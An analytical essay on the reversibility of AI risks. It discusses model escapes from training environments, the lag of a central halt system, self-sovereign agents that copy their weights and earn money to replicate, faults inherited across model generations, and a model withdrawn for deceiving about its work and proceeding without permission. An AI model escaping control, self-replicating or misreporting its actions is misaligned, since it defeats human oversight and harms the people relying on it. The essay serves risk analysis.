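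OpenAI also had its own models attack the new defences. They found weaknesses in almost every service still connected to the outside, which the company then repaired. But TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that OpenAI does not consider complete isolation feasible yet, and accepts that stronger models may find unknown weaknesses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sensibly concludes that the company should not rely on isolation alone.

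The measure most relevant to reversibility is a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes one that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a job, and also halts the output if the system itself fails.

The 35 seconds are counted from the decision, though. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, it aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false before they are expected to pause the work, so the whole sequence could take an hour. If the July intrusion lasted two or three days, the agents were taking a few hundred recorded actions an hour. An hour is much better than a weekend, but it is still long enough for an agent to send out something that nobody can take back.

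### What would make an escape permanent

The halt order works because OpenAI's models run on OpenAI's computers. Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, makes this the central point of *On the Loose*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He calls the July agents "rogue" because they acted without any human's knowledge or approval, but not "sovereign", because they did not copy their weights to other machines or try to get computing power of their own. So, as a last resort, someone could have unplugged the computers they ran on.

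Ball takes the idea of sovereign AI from *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper by the computer scientist Dawn Song and colleagues in Singapore and Berkeley. They imagine an agent that earns money online, for instance by designing posters, pays for its own computing, and uses what is left to start new copies of itself. Such an agent must be able to make its own decisions, buy what it needs, move between computing providers and adapt its methods when conditions change.

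Whether the agents multiply depends on whether their work earns more than they cost to run. Suppose a copy earns $12 a day, costs $10 a day to run, and needs $40 to start another. Each copy can then pay for a new one every 20 days, so the number of copies doubles in that time and one agent becomes about a thousand in under seven months. If competition between agents cuts daily earnings to $9, every copy loses money and eventually stops. Ball expects such competition in ordinary online work, so he suspects that many agents would turn to crime, which sometimes pays better.

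In the profitable case, the authorities would have to shut down more than half the copies every 20 days just to make the number fall, and any they missed could start multiplying again once the search relaxed. This is why copied weights change the answer to the test's first question. An operator who controls the only copy can shut it down with one decision, but after a successful escape somebody has to find every copy, on the machines of companies and governments that may not want to help.

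Ball thinks sovereign agents are inevitable, and some people, a few of them well funded, have told him they intend to release them on purpose. They would not need to steal a model, because the weights of Kimi K3 are already public. He thinks restricting open-weight models would not solve the problem and might weaken people's defences. He instead wants an identification system, which nobody has built, that would let banks and computing providers refuse to deal with criminal agents. People could then limit the harm without finding every copy.

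His essay is a forecast, and he gives no example of an agent that already supports itself in this way. Frontier models are also expensive to run, as he acknowledges, and computing on that scale usually requires an account with a provider that asks who is paying. Ordinary malicious software needs neither expensive computing nor such an account. The Conficker worm infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards. The world has put up with it, although it has never gone away entirely and investigators were still finding it more than ten years later.

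The two escapes at OpenAI in 2026 were reversible, apart from the loss of some secrets, and neither was close to existential. An escape would probably be irreversible if the model copied itself to outside machines and could earn enough to keep running. It would be existential only if the model could also take control of things people cannot do without, or defeat everyone trying to contain it, and present models have not shown that they can do either. Ball does not think human extinction is likely, though he considers a genuine loss of control "entirely possible". The escapes were also useful, since OpenAI tightened its defences after each one. Grey and Segerie point out that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe in this way, which makes small, recoverable failures worth studying closely.

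### Letting AI systems design their successors

Handing AI research to AI models is less of a single act than the other two, but it happens through decisions that can be dated. A company decides to train a particular model using an older model's work, and then decides whether the new model should take over. The handover has begun. At Anthropic, the share of in-house research and development that AI systems did with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent in the five months to August 2026, according to a Cambridge paper described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and that it raised unresolved safety questions about systems that help to build stronger ones.

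An older model can pass on a fault to a new one in several ways. It may write the examples that the new model learns from. It may grade the new model's answers during training, and if it overlooks flattery or false claims of success, it ends up rewarding them. It may write the training software, where a mistake can have effects that appear much later. It may also run the tests used to decide whether the new model is safe, and it is likely to miss the faults that it shares.

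An AI model can pass faults to another through training data that looks harmless. In an experiment published in 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those sequences then said much more often that owls were its favourite animal, although the sequences contained no reference to owls. Bad behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered out suspicious material. The effect seemed to require that both models start from the same base, as they do when a company improves its own line of models.

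Faults are more likely to persist across generations of a model if the checks are not independent. Suppose a model has 100 hidden faults, and the checks on each new generation catch half of those that remain. After five generations, about three are left. Now suppose the checkers cannot see 20 of the 100 because they are models of the same family. After five generations, all 20 remain, along with two or three others. The company's count of known faults has still fallen each time, which looks like good evidence that the process works.

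People can break this pattern by checking the models themselves, or by using a model from a different developer. That gets harder as models become more capable and do more of the work. OpenAI expects its models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models. This may well be the only way to keep up, but the defence would then depend on models that may share the attacker's faults.

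A company can usually restore an older version of an AI model because it can keep the old weights. In September 2026 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-6.1 Astra when its tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and had not done, and more likely to press ahead with a task without asking for permission. OpenAI cancelled the release. According to the Wall Street Journal, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hopes to return to the same base model and redo the later training.

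This is a good example of a developer going back, but it was an unusually easy case. Testing revealed the faults before the public had the model, and GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so going without an upgrade was a small loss. Even so, OpenAI faced a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and avoiding "laziness", according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who is quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The new model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult work, which may be partly why it overstepped.

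A fault discovered several generations after it first appeared would be harder to remove, because the previous version would have it too. The company would need to work out when the fault began, restore a version from before then, and give up everything it had gained since, while its competitors kept their gains. Restoring an older model also would not undo the newer one's work. Code the newer model wrote would still be running in other companies' systems, and the research methods it discovered would be public or in rivals' hands.

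The people who decide whether to go back to an earlier version of an AI system also have to be able to tell that something is wrong. In an essay of 30 November 2026, summarised in Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI's leaders said that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They proposed limits on how far AI may outstrip people. If nobody can follow a system's work any longer, nobody has grounds for restoring an earlier version, even if its weights are still on file.

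On present evidence, letting AI systems help design their successors is reversible, because people still decide which models to train and release, their tests still catch some serious faults, and older versions still work and are not far behind. It is not yet existential either, since no one has shown that a harmful aim has persisted from one generation to the next in a model that people use. But it is a more direct route to an existential catastrophe than publishing weights, because it could produce a system that is much more capable than people and has a fault its checkers share. It would also be hard to tell when the practice became irreversible. A published file and an escaped agent both leave some record of the date, but a company could lose the ability to go back over a year of successful upgrades, none of which looked like a mistake.

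## Choices that become irreversible by accumulation

A series of upgrades that each looked sensible can leave a company, an industry or a country unable to go back. Suppose a society's growing reliance on AI makes it 15 percent more expensive each year to return to managing without it. After 20 years, going back costs about 16 times the original amount. If people would pay at most ten times the original cost, they lose the option in the seventeenth year, without anyone having made an important decision that year.

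### The race

The race between AI companies built up in this way. Musk and Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 after weeks of discussing their fear that profit-seeking giants, especially Google, would control AI. Roytburg reports that by 2017 the founders had realised advanced AI would cost more than a nonprofit could raise. In 2021 seven former OpenAI employees launched Anthropic as a safety-first company. They believed that leading on safety required building advanced models, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*. Musk started xAI in 2023, which gave Google a third new rival founded by people who said they feared AI.

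Musk admitted in July 2026 that founding OpenAI, from which Anthropic then split off, had "knock-on effects that accelerated AI, which wasn't really my intention". According to the transcript *Elon Musk on AI*, he added that "all roads lead to acceleration". The two remarks are hard to reconcile, because if AI would have accelerated anyway, founding OpenAI made little difference and he has less to regret.

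Musk could have foreseen part of this. OpenAI's founders believed the stakes were high. TIME's *The 'Oppenheimer Moment' That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* quotes Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A second well-funded lab gives the first a reason to hurry. Musk made much the same point to the governors in 2017, when he said that a lab that paused would have to answer to its shareholders, but by then he had already helped create the competitor. It was much harder to guess that OpenAI's own staff would found one of its strongest rivals, or that a chatbot would make the company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody knows how fast AI would have developed without OpenAI. Google might have kept its research in the laboratory for longer, or somebody else might have raised the money.

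The founders of each new lab could argue that a careful competitor is better than none. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, thinks this argument gives everybody else an excuse. In a debate with Rob Miles, he said of Anthropic, "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Miles thought Anthropic was well placed to handle the problem, but that it would be better if nobody were working towards superintelligence.

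Stuart Russell testified at Musk's trial that whichever company develops AGI first "would have a very big advantage" and an increasing lead, according to ABC News. A company that believes this has reason to hurry even if it would rather everyone went slowly, so the belief is enough to keep the race going even if it is false. So far, the lead in AI has not lasted as Russell's account would suggest. Google had it when Musk and Altman founded OpenAI, and by 2026 Musk thought Anthropic had it. But Russell was talking about AGI, and his claim would become more plausible if the leading model did most of the work of building its successor.

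No one can undo the founding of these companies, but the race between them is still reversible. Every year, though, more people have to agree to slow it down. In September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing "at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who understands the stakes. Axios found that executives increasingly doubted they could slow down safely on their own. When Amodei, Altman and Musk all endorsed a slower pace that month, investors began selling shares, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips, said a slowdown would not happen (Business Today's *Machine vs. man* reports both). Anthropic sold shares to the public two months later. In 2015 a few people over dinner could have decided not to start another lab, but by late 2026 a lasting slowdown needed the agreement of several companies and probably two governments, and many shareholders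 would have had to accept a loss.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control of society gradually, without any AI system seizing power or disobeying an instruction. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how. It describes two ways in which people keep institutions roughly on their side. People vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also have influence without trying, because economies, armies and governments cannot run without them. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence may matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

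People earn money by working, and firms make what people with money want. When Kulveit and colleagues wrote, pay for labour had stayed at around 60 percent of American national output for over a century. Anyone with enough computers can copy AI workers, which don't tire and have no minimum wage or payroll taxes. A firm whose managers check every decision may lose to one that lets AI decide. Young people stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, so human workers become a weaker alternative before AI has replaced them. As less income goes to people, firms have less reason to make what people need.

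States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Governments that live largely on oil money tend to be less responsive to citizens whose taxes they don't need, and a government living on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. Human police and soldiers can also refuse an order, which limits what a ruler can do to a crowd, but a ruler could use AI systems built never to refuse.

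Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, recommend and read, which weakens that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and testers could then bring out the same character in other companies' models with a few lines of text. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

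One of these systems may not be able to rescue the others. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if a government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, citizens would depend on the state for their living just when the state had stopped depending on them. Owning shares in AI companies is not a sure protection either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats were rich when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

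People could grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. This is close to the future Musk now predicts. In absolute disempowerment, businesses run by AI would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

The weakest step in the argument is from people no longer being needed to their no longer being able to object. Pensioners in most rich democracies neither work nor serve in the army, yet politicians compete for their votes. So people can keep a say after their labour stops mattering, as long as votes still count. But votes count because officials, judges and soldiers carry out the result, and most pensioners have children and former colleagues among them. The argument is hard to test because there has never been a democracy in which hardly anyone was needed.

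### Slow damage and sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses "decisive" risk to describe the usual picture, an abrupt and overwhelming event caused by very advanced AI. Under its "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over the years until some triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. These disruptions, such as fraud, disinformation, mass surveillance and lost jobs, are usually discussed as ethical or social problems.

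A power grid shows how this could work. Suppose it starts with 20 percent spare capacity and loses 2 points a year through neglect. A heatwave that raises demand by 10 percent causes no trouble in the first year. After six years, 8 percent is left, and an identical heatwave causes a blackout. Preventing that heatwave would only postpone the blackout until the next one of that size.

Accumulation also creates a problem for definitions. Ord wrote, in a passage Kasirzadeh quotes, that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". But ten setbacks that each removed 20 percent of the future's remaining expected value would leave about 11 percent of the original value. Together they would pass Greaves's 50 percent threshold for an existential catastrophe, although each would fall well short of it. Anyone who uses her test therefore has to apply it to the whole series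 as well as to each event.

Kasirzadeh compares the danger of accumulating AI harms to a frog in slowly heated water. But real frogs usually jump out, and societies also repair damage. Her hypothesis requires damage to outpace repairs for years in several systems at once, followed by a collapse that nobody can reverse. She shows that this is possible, but not that it is likely.

### Lock-in

Permanent loss can also come from too much stability. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of society as locked in at a given time if its long-run fate was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) calls this the best definition available. It covers rulers who could change course but never will, so showing that something is locked in doesn't require showing that change is impossible.

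In the past, regimes eventually ended because rulers died, supporters wavered, or inventions or foreign armies upset the order. Advanced AI could remove several of these causes. Forethought, drawing on Finnveden et al., imagines a government that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. It trains an AGI to enforce the constitution and puts it in charge of military and police robots. The government stores copies of the AGI in many places and regularly reloads the original to check that later versions haven't drifted, as if Americans could still ask James Madison what he had meant. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* adds that two countries could make a treaty that AI would keep enforcing even after both regretted it.

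A regime can secure all this in stages. Forethought describes rulers who can hold power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty. It calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how fast the risk of being overthrown falls. If the chance of failure stays at 10 percent in each period, the regime has a 59 percent chance of surviving the first five doubling periods, or 310 years, and will almost certainly fall eventually. If the chance of failure halves every period, from 10 percent to 5 and then 2.5, the regime has about an 81 percent chance of lasting indefinitely. Forethought's case therefore depends on rulers who keep getting better at staying in power, which most dictators in history have not done.

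Several things could still break such a regime. Its rulers would have to solve alignment well enough for an AI to keep one set of aims for centuries, which no developer can do now. Every copy would also share any fault in the original. A foreign rival could defeat the regime, which is why Forethought's main example has a single dominant power. A rule that made sense in 2040 might be disastrous in 2140, and the officials might disagree about what the founders would have wanted in a case they never imagined. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest points of his own case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" (Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*).

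Something similar can happen on a much smaller scale without a dictator. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms (2026)* describes a "trust trap" in which an assistant fits its user's preferences closely, so she trusts it and uses it more, and its influence then holds her to the preferences it learned at the start. She can override it at any time, but she has to notice when she should, and an assistant that flatters her makes that less likely.

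### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 AI leaders argued over whether people should deliberately hand decisions to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei thought humans would and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Alexandr Wang of Meta, a rival, had already written that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman had called curing cancer in exchange for losing "all agency and control and voice in the future" "a terrible sales pitch" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*). Dean Ball of OpenAI told Axios that expecting a handover was extremely common in AI safety circles, though not everyone who expected one thought it was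 good.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had repeatedly argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called the charge "absurd". He wrote that defenders of autocracy have claimed for millennia that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people should not trade self-determination for efficiency, and he thought the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". In his post, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he distinguishes governing from particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His view on automating tasks was "mixed", and he thought AI's work on building new AI might need limits. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling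 much the same products.

The Straits Times noted that he did not address two of his earlier remarks. In February, he told The New York Times that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, referring to decisions on which lives and safety depend. That fits his category of tasks, since a hospital can let AI read scans without letting it govern the country. In 2024, he predicted that AI systems "will be the leaders" and would order humans around. That is harder to reconcile with his post, although predicting something is not the same as wanting it.

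The line between tasks and governing is less firm than he suggests. An official lets AI draft a regulation, a tax office lets it choose whom to audit, and a minister accepts its advice because she has no time to check it. Each of these is a task, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that enough such tasks amount to government, even if elections continue. Amodei wrote that no single decision-maker would or should settle what to automate, and that governments, companies and consumers would each decide some of it. He meant this as reassurance, but it also describes how a handover could happen without anyone choosing it. Wang and Altman have the same problem, because their companies sell AI that does ever larger tasks.

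### Have people reversed such things before?

People have often abandoned arrangements that looked permanent. American railways once ran on more than twenty different track widths, and each company had locomotives and wagons to fit its own. In 1886, after months of preparation, railways across the South moved one rail on roughly 11,500 miles of track in about two days, so that their trains could run on the northern network. Drivers and refiners relied on leaded petrol for decades before governments banned it nearly everywhere. In both cases a workable substitute existed, and the people who had to make the change still had the power to make it.

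Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh leave out this kind of correction. In his reading, the feedback in their scenarios only makes matters worse, and people watch their own decline like "static onlookers". Workers have resisted new technology before. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers struck in 2023, demanding rules on AI. Jedlička expects more resistance this time because AI threatens skilled professionals, who are better placed to organise. He also doubts that disempowerment would be global, because the European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI very differently.

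Jedlička is right that a forecast that leaves out opposition is incomplete, and the September calls to slow down are some evidence of that opposition. But his examples partly support the other side. The Luddites lost, and the writers had leverage because the studios needed scripts, a need that Kulveit and colleagues expect to disappear. Countries that limit AI may also fall behind those that do not, which puts pressure on them to lift the limits. His best point is that people can react to the expectation of losing their leverage before they have lost it. They may not do so peacefully, and he thinks large-scale conflict over AI is plausible.

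### Signs that reversal is getting harder

Much of this disagreement is about measurable facts. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of national income, the share of output that AI produces, how many major corporate decisions AI mostly makes, and how complicated legislation has become. The last two rows of this table are not on their list, but they follow from the argument about losing the ability to notice and correct mistakes.

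| Measure | Worrying sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of national income | A long fall | Wages may rise at first and collapse later |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | A rising share | Managers may formally approve decisions they did not make |
| Complexity of new laws | Legislators need AI to understand them | Laws were hard to read before AI |
| How often staff overrule AI | A fall while the error rate stays the same | Staff may overrule less because the AI has improved |
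| People training for jobs AI can do | Numbers fall before AI does the job well | Fashion and pay also affect the choice of career |

In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages grow during the early stages of automation and collapse before AI can do every task. A worker who looked only at her pay would conclude that things were going well until shortly before her wages collapsed.

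Most of these figures measure how much people use AI, but heavy use can be reversible. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026. The company could go back if its engineers could still do the work themselves, but the percentage doesn't show whether they can. An organisation could find out by switching its AI off for one day a year, much as some hospitals already practise working without their computers, and recording what its staff could not do. If that list grew each year, the organisation would be losing its ability to go back, even if its AI worked well the rest of the time.

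## How forecasters estimate when the danger could arrive

An organisation can test whether it could still manage without AI by switching it off for a day, but estimating when a whole society will be unable to go back is much harder. The word "near-term" adds to the difficulty because it can refer to three different dates. The capability date is when an AI system that could cause the harm first exists. The deadline, or point of no return, is when people lose their last real chance to prevent the harm. The harm date is when the harm happens.

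The scenario *AI 2027* shows how these dates can differ. In the darker of its two endings, AI systems overtake the best human programmers in early 2027. That autumn, the people overseeing the leading company see evidence that its newest model is misaligned and vote to keep using it. The AI kills almost everyone in 2030. For more than two years before that, people enjoy new medicines and a booming economy, and most would think the worries had been exaggerated.

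Decades could pass between people's last chance to limit an AI system's power and the harm it causes. Suppose a dangerous system exists in 2028, people lose their last chance to limit its power in 2031, and it stops treating them well in 2080. Someone who says AI will cause no catastrophe in the next fifty years and someone who says there are about five years left to act would both be right. They are talking about different dates, though they sound as if they disagree about how fast AI is moving.

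The deadline for preventing a catastrophe can also come long after the capability date. By the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union had enough nuclear weapons to wreck civilisation, and governments can still prevent a nuclear war today.

Most forecasting methods estimate only the capability date, because researchers can measure progress towards it. Musk has given dates for all three and hasn't always made clear which he meant.

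### Musk's dated forecasts

Musk's earliest dated forecast appeared under his name in November 2014 in a comment on Edge, a website where scientists and writers discuss ideas, but the comment soon disappeared. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years*, his spokespeople confirmed that he had written it but said he had meant to email it privately to the site's founder, John Brockman. In the comment, Musk said that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, in which he had invested, had "no idea" how fast the field was moving.

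Musk made his later forecasts in public, giving one to The New York Times in 2020 and posting others on Twitter, later X, in 2022 and 2024. He made two at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, which The Star quotes in *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here*. He made two more in the July interview in *Elon Musk on AI*. Royle (2026) also quotes the one about money in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*.

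| When | What he said | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | There was a risk of "something seriously dangerous" within a "five year timeframe. 10 years at most" | November 2019, or 2024 at the latest | Too vague to score, though nothing clearly fits |
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in under five years | July 2025 | Wrong |
| May 2022 | He would "be surprised if we don't have AGI" by 2029 | 2029 | Open |
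| March 2024 | AI "will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Wrong |
| March 2024 | "By 2029, AI is probably smarter than all humans combined" | 2029 | Open |
| January 2026 | AI "smarter than any human by the end of this year", and "no later than next year" | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | Open |
| January 2026 | AI "smarter than all of humanity collectively" in five years | January 2031 | Open |
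| July 2026 | AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in "roughly five years" | Mid-2031 | Open, but "may" rules nothing out |
| July 2026 | Humans still in control in ten years: "I think it is unlikely" | July 2036 | Open, and too vague to score |
| July 2026 | "Money won't matter in 2036" | 2036 | Open, and clear enough to score |

The two forecasts marked wrong were for 2025. By then, AI was better than nearly everyone at some kinds of exam and competition mathematics, but people still did most office work better and had to check much of what AI produced.

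The forecast for 2026 and 2027 may be hard to settle even when those years arrive. Musk could claim success because AI has now proved theorems that defeated every mathematician who tried, but a critic could reply that it still can't do many jobs as well as a competent employee. "In control" is even vaguer, as the November dispute between Amodei and his rivals showed. A forecast about money is easier to settle because shops either accept it or don't.

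Musk's forecast about all of humanity was also about five years away in March 2024, January 2026 and July 2026. The predicted date moved back by about two years in those 28 months. The forecast could still come true, but his five-year estimate is very little help in judging when.

*Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, preserved Musk's 2014 comment in full along with readers' replies. Musk wrote that leading companies believed they could stop bad superintelligences from escaping onto the internet, but "That remains to be seen". One reader with a technical background replied that nothing from DeepMind would escape any time soon and that the remaining obstacles would take longer than five or ten years to overcome. The reader was right about the timing. OpenAI's models got out of their test environment in July 2026, 20 months after the ten years Musk had allowed, and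 they were not superintelligences. But Musk was right to doubt that companies could contain their systems.

Others have also predicted dates that were too early. Another reader in the same discussion quoted Yudkowsky saying in 2002 that the singularity, when AI overtakes human intelligence, would probably come between 2005 and 2020. Asked about Musk's forecast for 2036, Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Royle, "I don't think we can really predict what a future state looks like." Her doubt is reasonable for money and jobs in 2036, but forecasters who work from measurements usually attempt something narrower, such as when AI will be able to do a particular kind of work.

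### Extending the trend in task length

The most quoted measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs an AI model on the same tasks, and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The model's task length is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a task length of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours, though the model itself may need only a few minutes.

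METR originally found that task length doubled every seven months. For models released since 2024, it doubled about every three and a half months, or about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*. By early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had a task length of about 12 hours, but the newsletter Understanding AI points out that the uncertainty ranged from 5 to 66 hours. In May a METR graph showed Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours, and some people who follow AI panicked.

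The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long doubted that language models will lead to general intelligence, urged calm in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He objected that METR's graph covers only software tasks and that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar, since unreliability is the main problem with such systems. METR also publishes task lengths for 80 percent success, and by that standard Mythos Preview managed tasks of only about four hours.

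Extending the trend takes one line of arithmetic. If a model has task length L now and the length doubles every d months, then after t months it is

L × 2^(t/d)

Forecasts of how long after spring 2026 AI will be able to finish tasks that take a person a month (about 167 working hours) depend heavily on two choices.

| Starting point | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
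| 16 hours (succeeds half the time) | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 4 hours (succeeds 80 percent of the time) | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 |

All four dates come from the same measurements, and they span more than two years.

The trend is more reliable than the individual task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures, allowing for errors in the estimated times humans need for the tasks, some of which are based on a few attempts or a guess. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. The task lengths could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were consistently faster or slower than typical people. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, which the check could not rule out.

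Multiplying a task's length by the same amount doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. This helps anyone extending the recent trend, because the leading models passed half an hour some time ago.

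The most serious objection concerns METR's tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that a computer can score all of them, that none involves working with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. METR acknowledges all this. Real work often can't be scored by a computer, and a programmer who deletes a customer's records can't simply start again.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds longer and more open-ended tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models kept improving rapidly on tasks where a computer could check the answer, but were weaker at work that needs judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

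### Measuring how far AI speeds up its own development

Forecasts that assume a steady trend would give dates that are too late if AI sped up AI research. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR looked for this effect inside Anthropic, which gave it access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. The evaluators found that an index combining many test scores into one number had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8.

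Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this figure was uncertain. METR also warned that the index covers work that is easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

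Anthropic's own staff gave a much bigger number in informal polls. Those using the newest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a company doesn't speed up as much as the tasks AI speeds up most. If AI made 55 percent of the work 12 times faster and left the rest alone, the whole would take 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half the time, so a twelvefold gain on much of the staff's work is compatible with a twofold gain for the company.

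People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, but it had made them 19 percent slower. METR's follow-up with 57 programmers may have missed the programmers and tasks that gain most from AI, so the true speed-up could be much higher than the one it measured (METR, 2026).

Readers have to take much of the Anthropic study on trust, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. That is a respectable reason, but withholding the evidence also suits a company that was about to sell shares. METR is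 more credible than Anthropic here because it takes no payment from AI companies for this work, though it does accept free use of their models.

Part of the speed-up may come from better training rather than from AI agents doing research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company started training them to reason at length by rewarding correct answers. Nobody attributed that to AI agents, because they weren't good enough at research at the time. Anthropic's models made no such jump until late 2025, and that jump may be the same improvement in training arriving later.

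If a new training method explains the faster pace, it would have raised the pace once and then left it at the higher level. If AI is speeding up its own development, each better model would speed up the next, so the pace should keep rising through 2027. METR saw no serious obstacle that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and was not confident.

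An earlier test outside the companies found smaller gains. In July 2026 METR tested six models on a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model as fast as they can. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and that each further 1 percent improvement cost about $2,500 in human work. With up to $10,000 to spend per run, the best two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found improvements of about 1 and 1.5 percent. The other gains METR describes, from GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise. Newer models may well do better, and a 1 percent improvement still matters if a company can run thousands of agents to look for more.

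### The fall in pretraining loss

A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives another measurement, the loss of the company's models since 2022 on a sample of its own code. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, which, in the units researchers normally use, means that it typically gave the correct next piece a probability of 37 percent. The first model to produce groundbreaking mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, or 47 percent.

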